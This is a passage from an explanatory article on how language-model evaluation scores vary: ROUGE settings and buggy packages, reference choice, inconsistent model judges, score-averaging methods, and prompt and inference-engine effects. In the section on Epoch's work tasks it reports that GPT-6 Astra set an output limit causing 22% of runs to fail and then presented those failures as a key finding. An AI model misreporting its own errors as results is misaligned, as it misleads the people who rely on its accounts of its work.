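Lin used a different example to show why word order matters. The reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" both get a ROUGE-1 of 0.75 and a ROUGE-2 of 0.33, although the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L separates them, with 0.75 for the first and 0.50 for the second. But ROUGE-L counts only one common subsequence, so "the gunman police killed" also gets 0.50, while its ROUGE-2 is 0.67. Few papers use the other variants in Lin's package, such as ROUGE-W, which gives more weight to unbroken runs of matching words, and ROUGE-S, which counts matching pairs of words in the same order, with gaps allowed.

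### The settings

Stemming removes word endings before the comparison, so that "flooding" matches "flood". In the example above, it raises ROUGE-1 from 0.77 to 0.92, ROUGE-2 from 0.18 to 0.55 and ROUGE-L from 0.46 to 0.62. It also accounts for the 3-point rise in CiteBench's scores. But stemming can hide mistakes. With it, "the gunman kill police" gets a perfect ROUGE-1.

The original software can also ignore stopwords, which are common words such as "the" and "on". Its stopword list has about 600 words, including numbers and the names of days and months, according to the documentation for Google's *ROUGE score*, a widely used package. With this setting on, a summary that wrongly said the flood happened on Tuesday would get a perfect score, because the software would delete the day. But removing stopwords can bring scores closer to human judgements. When Lin removed them from one set of 100-word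 summaries of several documents each, the correlation between ROUGE-1 and human scores rose from 0.48 to 0.86.

Truncation cuts every text after a set number of words or bytes. It matters most when evaluators report recall, because adding words to a summary can never lower its recall, and a summary that repeated the whole article would have very high recall.

The weight β sets the balance between precision and recall:

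F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1 this is F1, and a higher β gives recall more weight. If precision is 0.40 and recall is 0.60, the score is 0.48 with β = 1 and 0.50 with β = 1.2, and it approaches the recall of 0.60 as β grows. For DUC, Lin set β so high that only recall counted. That made sense when each task set a length for the summaries, but evaluators now usually report F1 on full-length texts.

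ROUGE-L also has two versions. The sentence-level version treats each text as one long sequence. The summary-level version finds the LCS of each reference sentence with every summary sentence, then counts the reference words that appear in at least one of these subsequences. Suppose the reference is "The flood damaged two bridges. Schools closed on Monday." and the summary has the same two sentences in the opposite order. The sentence-level LCS contains only the five words of the longer sentence, so the sentence-level score is 5/9 ≈ 0.56, while the summary-level score is 1.

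The two versions are named rougeL and rougeLsum in Google's package. The package splits text into sentences at line breaks, so a user whose texts have none must turn on another setting to split them.

If there are several references, Lin's method scores the summary against each one and keeps the best score. His software repeats this with each reference left out in turn and averages the results. Other packages, such as Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score*, let the user choose between the best score and the average. *ROUGE Score* also leaves stemming off by default.

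### How many published scores can anyone check?

In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) searched 100,582 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, and from five large AI conferences. He found 2,834 papers that computed ROUGE scores and reviewed 831 codebases linked to them. A paper met his basic criteria for reproducibility if it named its ROUGE package and settings, named a package that has no settings, or came with code for its complete ROUGE evaluation.

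Only 20% of the papers met the criteria. Just 5% listed their settings, 35% cited a package, and 12% released code with a usable ROUGE evaluation. Grusky did not run the code, so the 20% is the share of papers with enough information to attempt a reproduction. The share whose scores would match is probably lower. He compares his figure with the 39% of psychology studies that a large project reproduced, but that project repeated the experiments, so the two percentages measure different things.

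Grusky also tested 17 ROUGE packages that at least two papers had cited. He ran them on about 13,000 news summaries and compared their scores with those from ROUGE-1.5.5, Lin's original program. All but one of the packages had errors. Of the papers that cited a package, 76% (755 papers) cited one that computed wrong scores. If papers that name no package choose their software in a similar way, the total is over 2,000, but nobody can tell which papers they are.

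The test was strict, because a package failed if any of its scores differed even slightly from the original. Some packages got almost every score wrong, while one got only 4% wrong. Without stemming, Google's package matched the original exactly on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, but its stemmer changed 14% of ROUGE-1 scores. Its rougeL function got 97% of ROUGE-L scores wrong because it computes the sentence-level version. Its rougeLsum function got every score right without stemming. Users could have avoided this error by reading the documentation, but someone who sees only "ROUGE-L" in a paper can't tell which version was used.

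### One baseline, many scores

Grusky scored the same summaries under different settings to measure how much the settings matter. The summaries came from Lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of an article. The articles came from CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of about 300,000 news stories whose bullet-point highlights serve as references. The table shows how much each change in settings moved the scores, on a scale of 0 to 100.

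| Change | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| Turn on stemming | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Use β = 1.2 instead of 1 | +1.33 | +0.61 | +1.21 |
| Split sentences at every full stop | 0 | 0 | −3.44 |
| Don't split the text into sentences | 0 | 0 | −11.17 |
| Ignore stopwords | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| *Average gap between the five leading models* | *0.50* | *0.18* | *0.53* |

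Turning on stemming moves ROUGE-1 by more than three times the average gap between leading models. Teams use different settings. If they all used the same ones, much of this effect would cancel out. The models BART and PEGASUS have published ROUGE-1 scores of 44.16 and 44.17, but according to Grusky, only the PEGASUS score includes stemming. If stemming helped BART as much as it helped Lead-3, BART would be ahead by about 1.7 points. This is a rough guess, because Grusky measured the effect on one baseline and one dataset.

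Rerunning the original software doesn't always reproduce a paper's ROUGE scores, because the default settings can change. BART's developers appear to have used the files2rouge package when stemming was off by default. Stemming has been on by default since August 2020, so someone who runs the current version on the same summaries will get different scores.

The β = 1.2 in the table comes from a mistake in how a package developed at Microsoft, the most frequently cited of the faulty ones, computes ROUGE-L. ROUGE-1.5.5 has one parameter, usually 1.2, that controls the bonus for unbroken runs in ROUGE-W, and another, usually 0.5, that balances precision and recall. The package's version history indicates that its developers confused the two. Since most researchers who write image captioning software use this package, Grusky concludes that nearly every paper in that field reports the wrong F-score.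 Comparisons within the field may still be fair, because the papers share the error, but their scores aren't comparable with ROUGE-L scores from elsewhere.

Grusky then showed that a faulty package could make Lead-3 outscore the best published model he listed. With the original software, Lead-3 had a ROUGE-1 of 40.34 on the test set, and the best model had 47.78. With the faulty package at its default settings, the same Lead-3 summaries scored 73.89. The package treats every character as a word, which inflates scores because almost any two English texts share most of their letters. For example, "High water harmed a pair of river crossings" shares no words with the sentence about the flood and bridges, so its ROUGE-1 is 0. Counting letters instead gives 0.58. The package runs ROUGE-1.5.5 in the background, so Grusky could have truthfully reported using the official software.

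### The choice of reference

Even with correct software and fixed settings, ROUGE scores still depend on who wrote the reference. *References Matter* (2025) measures this effect on three datasets that have several human summaries of each document. The largest test used SummEval, which has 100 news articles with 11 references each, and summaries of those articles by 20 systems. Sixteen of the systems dated from 2017 to 2019, and the other four were language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

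The researchers picked one reference at random for each article, scored all the systems and ranked them. They did this 100 times and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For ROUGE-1 the average was 0.51, which means that roughly one pair of systems in four switched order between two sets of references. For BLEURT, a metric that uses a language model trained on human ratings, the average was 0.86, or about one pair in fourteen. ROUGE needed five to ten references per article to be as stable as BERTScore with one. BERTScore compares words by numerical representations of their meaning, so synonyms can count as partial matches. Most summarization datasets have only one reference per document.

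Rankings were stable on DUC2004, where summaries have at most 75 characters and the average tau for ROUGE-1 was 0.99. The researchers suspect that the short length caused this. Larger gaps between models may also have helped, because a randomly chosen reference is much less likely to reverse a large gap. The four language models' ROUGE-1 scores were spread over 10 points on DUC2004 and less than 2 on SummEval.

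Human summaries don't score well on this metric either. When the researchers scored SummEval's human summaries against each other, they averaged 28.5 out of 100 on ROUGE-L. For a typical article, the best and worst human summaries were about 35 points apart on ROUGE-1. The original CNN/Daily Mail highlights, which served as the references for all of Grusky's scores, scored lower against the ten newer references than nearly every system's summaries did. A model can therefore lose points for writing a better summary than the reference.

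### What word overlap can't detect

The table scores four more or less successful summaries against "The flood damaged two bridges on Monday", without stemming.

| Summary | Is it accurate? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flood damaged two bridges on Tuesday | No | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| On Monday the flooding damaged bridges | Yes | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| High water harmed a pair of river crossings | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
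| Monday on bridges two damaged flood the | Unreadable | 1.00 | 0 | 0.14 |

The only false statement has the highest ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. One wrong name, number or date costs a summary only a few n-gram matches with the reference, while an accurate paraphrase can lose all of them. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a factually correct answer gets a lower ROUGE score because it uses synonyms.

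Researchers have often used ROUGE to label answers as right or wrong when testing methods for detecting hallucinations, which are statements that a model has made up. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that the methods' measured performance fell sharply when a language model supplied the labels instead. ROUGE had mislabeled both right and wrong answers, partly because it is sensitive to the length of the answer.

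In *Why is ROUGE so popular?* (2022), Reiter describes a student whose summarization models had good ROUGE scores, although every summary the student showed him was deeply flawed and many contained hallucinations. He also reports a study of summaries of medical consultations, which doctors had to correct before use. The researchers compared several metrics with the time the corrections took. Edit distance, a simple count of the characters that must change to turn one text into another, predicted correction time better than any of seven ROUGE variants. Its correlation with correction time was still only 0.55, and Reiter thinks a useful metric needs at least 0.7.

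ROUGE is useful because it is cheap to run, works in many languages with little adaptation, and gives the same result every time if the software, settings and references stay the same. Lin also found that, for 100-word summaries of single documents, systems' average ROUGE-2 scores had a correlation with their average human scores of 0.84 on the 2001 data and 0.99 on the 2002 data. The correlations were lower for summaries of several documents.

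However, Lin's human judges rated only how much of a reference's content a summary covered, so these correlations don't show whether ROUGE detects made-up facts. They also apply only to averages over many summaries by systems from 2001 to 2003. For individual summaries, *References Matter* found weak correlations with human ratings at best, and weaker ones for language models than for older systems. On its GUMSum data, which covers 12 genres, GPT-4o scored about 2 points higher than Claude 3.5 on ROUGE-1, but human raters preferred Claude on coherence, fluency and relevance.

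ROUGE is still a reasonable way to check whether a new version of a system covers much more or less of the reference content than the previous one, if nothing else in the evaluation changes, but it is poor evidence that one good language model summarizes better than another.

### From ROUGE to model judges

According to figures Reiter quotes, every paper that introduced a new summarization model at the main language-processing conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used no other metric. Researchers have since added other metrics but still commonly use ROUGE. *References Matter* surveyed summarization papers from three conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 79% used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore. *Information Satisfaction* (2026), a study of summarization metrics, computes precision, recall and F1 for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, alongside scores from a language model.

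In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 text-generation papers published between 2020 and 2025, and checked samples by hand. ROUGE and BERTScore were still the dominant automatic metrics for summarization. The researchers attribute this partly to datasets that come with a single reference, which ROUGE can use quickly. In a sample of 50 papers, only 11% of the mentions of ROUGE stated which quality it was supposed to measure. Some of those papers used it for relevance and others for grammar and redundancy.

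The largest change was the rise of model judges, which are language models prompted to rate a text, for example from 1 to 5 for coherence. Most judges work without a reference, so they don't penalize a summary for wording that differs from one, and they can compare the summary's claims with the article. Fewer than 1% of the papers used judges before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. Over the six years, the share of papers using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%.

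Of the 679 papers that used an automated judge, only 37% compared it with human ratings. Where such comparisons existed, judges agreed moderately well with people on overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and coherence was about 0.4 or lower.

Judge models also give different answers to the same prompt. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, gave three open-weight models the same prompts three times with the same settings. On SummaC, a benchmark for factual errors in summaries, each model judged whether a summary was consistent with its article. The table shows the agreement between each model's three runs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and its accuracy against human labels. Accuracy is the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries.

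| Judge | Agreement with itself | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Researchers usually look for agreement of at least 0.8, which none of the judges reached. On MT-Bench, where the judge chooses the better of two chatbot conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

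A judge's average accuracy can be stable even if its verdicts on individual summaries change between runs. Qwen3-32B's accuracy varied by only about 0.3 points because many of its changes cancelled out. Turning sampling off makes a judge repeatable, but Haldar and Hockenmaier advise against it because accuracy fell. Their evidence is weak, since the drops were 0.7 points or less and no larger than the usual variation between runs. A better reason to keep sampling on is that taking a majority vote gains between 1.2 and 2.5 points, although it triples the cost.

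Some of the inconsistency may come from the questions. When human experts rated SummEval's summaries, their agreement was 0.80 on factual consistency but only 0.40 on relevance. Haldar and Hockenmaier also tested no proprietary models, and newer judges may be more consistent.

The variation matters most when comparing models with close scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public services, uses the older GPT-4o Mini as its judge. Its developers ran the judge ten times on 200 items per task and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the average scores. The intervals were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. That is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. The developers therefore recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers.

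Judges that compare two summaries at a time can also contradict themselves by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Who can we trust?* (2026) found large differences between models in how often this happened on SummEval.

The prompt given to a model judge is also a setting that varies between papers, like stemming in ROUGE. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) compares three papers that used model judges to rate fluency on SummEval. One prompt included the benchmark's own definition of fluency along with irrelevant material, another used a new definition, and the third had no definition. The papers also showed the judges one or two summaries at a time, whereas SummEval's human raters saw five summaries of an article side by side.

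## Averaging scores into one number

Evaluators average the scores for individual answers over the questions in a benchmark, and often over several benchmarks too. They can calculate this average in several ways, so two evaluators who agree on every individual score can still rank the models differently.

### Subjects of unequal size

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions on one subject and 900 on another, and a model gets 90% right in the small subject and 60% in the large one. The macro-average is the mean of the two subject scores, (90 + 60) / 2 = 75%. The micro-average counts every question equally. The model has 90 + 540 = 630 right answers out of 1,000, so its micro-average is 63%. A second model that gets 70% in the small subject and 65% in the large one has a macro-average of 67.5% and a micro-average of 65.5%. It scores 7.5 points lower than the first model on the macro-average but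 2.5 points higher on the micro-average.

MMLU's 57 subjects average about 247 test questions each, but some have only 100. A macro-average weights every subject equally, at 1.8%. A micro-average weights every question equally, so a subject with 100 questions counts for 0.7% of the score and one with 1,500 would count for 10.7%. If a model got 60% in that large subject and 80% in all the others, its macro-average would be 79.6% and its micro-average 77.9%.

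Evaluators use both the macro-average and the micro-average. *MMLU reproducibility issue* (ykoreeda, 2023), a user's thread on the first Open LLM Leaderboard's site, reported that the macro-average of the subject scores did not match the main MMLU entry. The staff replied that the leaderboard showed the plain average of the subject scores, which is the macro-average, and closed the thread without explaining the mismatch. Later versions of EleutherAI's harness, the software behind that leaderboard, report the micro-average, which weights each subject by its number of questions.

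The micro-average estimates how often a model would correctly answer a question chosen at random from the benchmark. This is useful if the mix of questions resembles something a user cares about. MMLU's mix probably doesn't, because students collected whatever questions they could find free online, so the macro-average seems the better default. But the macro-average is also partly arbitrary, because splitting one subject into two doubles its weight even if the questions stay the same.

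### Correcting for guessing

A score of 25% is what guessing gives on a four-option test, but on MATH it takes real ability. Chance correction rescales a score *s* so that the guessing rate *b* becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

corrected score = (s − b) / (1 − b)

The formula assumes that a model can answer a share *k* of the questions correctly and picks at random on the rest. Its score is then s = k + (1 − k) × b, and solving for *k* gives the formula. On a four-option test, this is equivalent to giving 1 point for a right answer and subtracting a third of a point for a wrong one, as some exams do.

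Chance correction doesn't change the order of models on a single test if the same *b* applies to all of them, but it can change their order in an average, as in this invented example.

| | Four-option test | Free-answer test | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, raw | 70% | 54% | 62.0% |
| Model B, raw | 85% | 38% | 61.5% |
| Model A, corrected | 60% | 54% | 57.0% |
| Model B, corrected | 80% | 38% | 59.0% |

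The correction rescales the 75 points between random guessing and a perfect score to run from 0 to 100. This increases B's lead on the four-option test from 15 points to 20, while A's 16-point lead on the other test stays the same.

Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the 2024 announcement of the second Open LLM Leaderboard, introduced this correction for an average over six benchmarks. Two of them, the level-5 MATH problems and a test of following instructions called IFEval, have no answer options to guess from, so their scores didn't change. The correction made a large difference on GPQA. The corrected scores showed that most models were barely above the guessing rate on it, whereas raw averages had made it look easier than MMLU-Pro.

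Corrected scores are easy to misread next to raw ones. On GPQA, the pretrained Llama-3-70B had a corrected score of 19.67 and the version trained to follow instructions had 4.92, which Hugging Face described as a loss of 15 points. GPQA questions have four options, so the raw accuracies were about 39.8% and 28.7%, a difference of 11 points.

Evaluators also have to decide what to do with scores below the guessing rate. In Hugging Face's example of a reversed ranking, model A gets 0 on a free-answer test and 52 on a two-option test, while model B gets 10 and 40. The raw means are 26 for A and 25 for B. The formula turns A's 52 into 4 and B's 40 into −20, so the means become 2 and −5, and A stays ahead. Hugging Face instead treated both two-option scores as roughly zero, since either could come from guessing, which gives A a mean of almost 0 and B a mean of 5. This is sensible for a model that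 guesses, but the ranking reverses only because B's negative score is set to zero.

The assumed guessing rate can be wrong. The leaderboard used 10% for all of MMLU-Pro, but a user, ekurtic, reported in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that only 83% of the questions have ten options, while the other 17% have between three and nine. The true guessing rate is therefore between 10.2% (if all of those other questions had nine options) and 14.0% (if all had three). A model that guessed every answer would get a corrected score of up to 4.4% instead of 0. The leaderboard's staff agreed with the objection.

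The error is small for better models. A raw score of 50% is corrected to 44.4% if the guessing rate is 10% and to 43.2% if it is 12%. To fix the error, ekurtic first suggested correcting each question by its own number of options, then proposed grouping the questions by number of options, correcting each group and averaging the groups. With eight groups, this macro-average would give the ten-option questions only an eighth of the weight, although they make up 83% of the benchmark. The staff said they could implement the proposal in the next release, but later closed the thread for inactivity.

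Even with the right *b*, the correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that can always rule out two wrong options out of four, and guesses between the other two, scores 50%. The formula turns this into 33%, as if the model knew a third of the answers.

### Counting wins

HELM's mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats on each benchmark, averaged over the benchmarks. It uses only the order of the models, not the size of their scores, so it can combine accuracy, F1 and ROUGE into one ranking despite their different scales.

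The drawback is that a model's mean win rate depends on which other models are on the list. Suppose A and B are the only models, and A beats B on two tests out of three. A's mean win rate is 2/3 and B's is 1/3. Then models C and D are added to the list.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 80% | 70% | 50% | 45% |
| Test 2 | 82% | 71% | 50% | 47% |
| Test 3 | 60% | 63% | 62% | 61% |
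| Mean score | 74% | 68% | 54% | 51% |
| Mean win rate | 6/9 | 7/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |

On each of the first two tests, A beats all three rivals and B beats two. On test 3, B beats all three and A beats none. B now leads by 7/9 to 6/9, although neither model's scores have changed. A loses first place because of a test on which all four models are within 3 points of each other, and its leads of 10 and 11 points on the other tests count no more than a lead of 0.1 would. The Borda count, an election method that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them, has the same weakness.

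Elo ratings, used in chess, are also based on wins and losses but give more credit for beating a strong opponent. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) uses them to compare 288 models on 452 public benchmarks for the kinds of work a bank does. Each benchmark that two models share counts as a match between them. Hudson weights each match by the product of three factors, each between 0 and 1: how well the benchmark separates the ten best recent models, how many recent models have a score on it, and how new those models are. A benchmark with factors of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of only 0.054. Saturated tests lose influence automatically, but so do specialized tests that few developers report, which Hudson acknowledges as a limitation for a bank interested in compliance.

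Elo would probably not help A in the example above, because B won seven of its nine matches and A won six. Elo is more useful when models have taken different tests, because a model's win rate then depends heavily on which opponents it faced.

### One scale for models that took different tests

Developers usually test their models on different sets of benchmarks, so a plain average of reported scores would favour developers who chose easy tests. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. Only 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score.

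Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. It uses scores from 41 of them, according to Epoch AI, and gives each benchmark a logistic curve that links a model's index value to its expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

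*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* determines how steeply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

In an invented example with *a* = 0.2, one model scores 88% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one. If its capability is 160, the easy test's difficulty must be 150 and the hard test's 170. A second model takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so its capability is 170. A third takes only the easy test and also scores 50%, so its capability is 150. The second and third models have the same score and no test in common, but the first model's results show that they are 20 points apart. The real index fits the values for all models and benchmarks at once to match the known scores as closely as possible.

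The formula depends only on differences, so the scale needs fixed points, just as Celsius uses the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at medium effort, at 150. Zero on this scale has no special meaning, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than GPT-5.

An index like this can track progress for longer than any single benchmark, because researchers can add new tests as old ones saturate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method, found a linear rise in capability over time, although the fit used neither release dates nor computing power. Epoch AI has since calculated that the best models gained 14 points a year after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

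The main assumption, that one number can describe a model's ability on every benchmark, holds only roughly. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version.

The method also assumes that all scores on a benchmark are comparable. Lin and Lin note that the fit includes scores that other organizations have reported, so differences in how those organizations scored MMLU, for example, can appear in the index as differences in capability.

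Epoch publishes its scores with 90% intervals, which are wide compared with the gaps between leading models. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are all within 1.5 points of that score. LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B, which swapped places on MMLU when the scoring method changed, score 109.7 and 103.9, and their intervals also overlap.

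### Weights that people choose

In Epoch's index, the fit determines how informative each benchmark is about a model. Other organizations set the weights themselves. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, selects benchmarks for its Intelligence Index and gives them fixed weights. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the company also publishes indexes for single professions, such as law or finance, which weight capabilities by how often each one appears in that field's tasks.

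These weights are easier to understand than a statistical fit, and users can disagree with them. Suppose model X scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in coding, and model Y scores 66 and 72. X is ahead only if mathematics has a weight above about 46%. Weighting by frequency assumes that common tasks matter most, which may be wrong in medicine or law, where a rare mistake can do the most harm.

Changes to an index can look like changes in the models. Le Recul's French comparison, *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), found that other comparisons were quoting an outdated version of an independent index. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on that version, but the two tied at 53 on the current one.

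Equal weights can also skew an average. One that included the full MATH test, MATH-500 and the level-5 problems would count much the same ability three times. To measure this effect, Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks, with identical scores, to their collection. With equal weights, models moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. With Lin and Lin's own method, which gives less weight to benchmarks whose descriptions resemble many others, they moved by an average of 0.63 places. However, the two methods were about equally good at predicting how models would rank on benchmarks left out of the fit.

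The spread of scores also affects how much a benchmark counts. The GPQA Diamond scores in OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra are all within 3.4 points of each other, so in a plain average of two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond could separate those models by at most 1.7 points. A benchmark with scores from 20% to 80% could separate them by up to 30 points and would determine nearly the whole ranking, even though the two benchmarks have equal weights.

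### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders check each result against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet, and the score is the share of requirements met. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported an average of 65% for both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but none of this work was good enough to use without revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of its test runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

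A month later, Hong (2026) tested the two companies' newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the index score for Claude Fable 5.2. The score for GPT-6.2 Astra is approximate, based on Mowshowitz's statement in *AI #195* (2026) that the model matches Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch's work tasks |
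|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |

The two newer models roughly tie on the index but are 17 points apart on the work tasks. If the tasks and grading stayed the same between the two reports, OpenAI's newer model scored about 8 points higher than its predecessor on the index but no higher on Epoch's work tasks. According to Mowshowitz, Artificial Analysis' index also separates the two newer models, but by only three points.

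Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark scores and performance on work tasks can diverge because benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for them. If all 41 benchmarks share these biases, combining their scores would not remove them. But the work tasks are a narrow sample too. They all come from Epoch, an organization that works with about 40 kinds of benchmark and makes charts, and a model's average depends on which tasks Epoch keeps. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Keeping it would have raised that model's average.

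### Should unlike metrics go into one average?

Hudson argues that averaging raw scores mixes difficulty, scale and spread into "a single number that means little". Adding an MMLU accuracy to a ROUGE score implies that a point on one is worth a point on the other, which nobody has reason to believe. Faults in one benchmark also affect the average, so the old MATH grader distorted the Open LLM Leaderboard's overall ranking too.

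The case for averaging is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Lin and Lin rescaled each benchmark's scores to the same mean and spread, took a plain average for each model, and compared the resulting ranking with rankings on benchmarks they had left out. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical orders, was 0.83 for models with at least three scores on a core set of ten benchmarks, and 0.77 for a broader group. Their much more elaborate method reached 0.84 and 0.80. The plain average has no natural unit, but it is meaningful because it predicts model rankings on other benchmarks well.

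People who have to pick one model will combine the scores somehow, if only in their heads, and a published formula at least lets others see the weights. Averaging is therefore reasonable for following progress or drawing up a shortlist, provided the scores are first put on a common scale. It is a poor way to choose between two models with similar scores for a particular job. Hugging Face advised users to look at the benchmarks closest to their own needs, because results on its six benchmarks were not always correlated, and Epoch AI has planned to let users build its index from a subset of benchmarks they choose.

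## How prompts, software and providers change a score

Two teams can use the same questions, metric and averaging method and still publish different scores for one model. Rewording the instructions usually makes little difference to current reasoning models' scores on simple question-and-answer tests, but switching scaffolds has changed one model's score by more than 35 points.

Scores also vary when an evaluator repeats a test without changing anything. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. If an evaluator rewrites a prompt and the score rises by 3 points, the gain may therefore be random variation.

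### The wording of the prompt

Epoch AI found four different prompt templates for GPQA Diamond in four pieces of evaluation software, even though the benchmark's 198 four-option questions leave evaluators little to decide except the instructions around them. EleutherAI's harness, for example, adds "Let's think step by step" and uses a default temperature of 0 for models it reaches over the internet. OpenAI's simple-evals tells the model to end with a line in a fixed format and uses a temperature of 0.5. The code for gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, has a shorter instruction and uses 1.0.

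Epoch ran gpt-oss with different templates and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap of 12 answers on 198 questions. The difference was not statistically significant, and Epoch saw variation of this size even when it kept the set-up the same.

Evaluators can also reword the questions themselves. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. They kept the order of the options and tested 34 models, which had to reply with only the number of an option. On average, a model gave at least two different answers across the original question and its paraphrases for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

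This is consistent with Epoch's result, because a model can change many answers and keep nearly the same score. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each asked in two wordings, and 150 of its answers differ. If 60 go from right to wrong, 50 from wrong to right and 40 from one wrong answer to another, its score falls by 1 percentage point. A model also has more chances to change an answer across six wordings than across two.

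The experiments also differed in other ways. Epoch changed the instructions but not the questions, and its model reasoned before answering. Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models, most of them small, and none reasoned in the main experiment. They left out GPQA because its questions were too technical to paraphrase reliably, so they didn't measure how stable answers to those questions are. Epoch used 198 questions, which are too few to rule out a small effect from the template.

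Paraphrasing lowered most scores. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the paraphrases, five did about the same and one did better. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the original questions in training. The paraphrases may also be slightly less clear than the originals, since a language model wrote them and the researchers had not yet checked them by hand. The models' rankings barely changed, with a Kendall's tau above 0.9 on every benchmark.

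A model that gives the same answer every time isn't necessarily accurate. Four of the weakest models had identical scores on all six benchmarks, all close to 25%, which suggests they picked the same option number whatever the question was. More consistent models tended to be less accurate among those with up to 15 billion parameters, but more accurate among larger ones.

### The software that runs the model

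An inference engine is the program that loads a model's weights and computes its output. Engines format prompts differently, have different default settings and do their arithmetic in different orders, though researchers often treat them as interchangeable.

In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) tested three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on six benchmarks. They ran each model in five ways: two that call Hugging Face's Transformers library, one that wraps that library in the LangChain package, and two that use the separate engines vLLM and Ollama. They repeated this in four modes, from greedy decoding to each program's default settings. The table shows how far scores moved from the plain Transformers baseline with greedy decoding, averaged over 14 metrics.

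| Model | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.9 points | 0.1 points | 5.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.9 points | 2.5 points | 1.1 points |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.2 points | 0.0 points | 1.0 points |

The second way of calling Transformers gave the same scores as the baseline. LangChain also used the same engine and weights, so Llama's 4.9-point difference must come from how LangChain prepares the prompt. Ollama uses a converted copy of the weights, and Masoudian and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the conversion from that of Ollama's prompt formatting.

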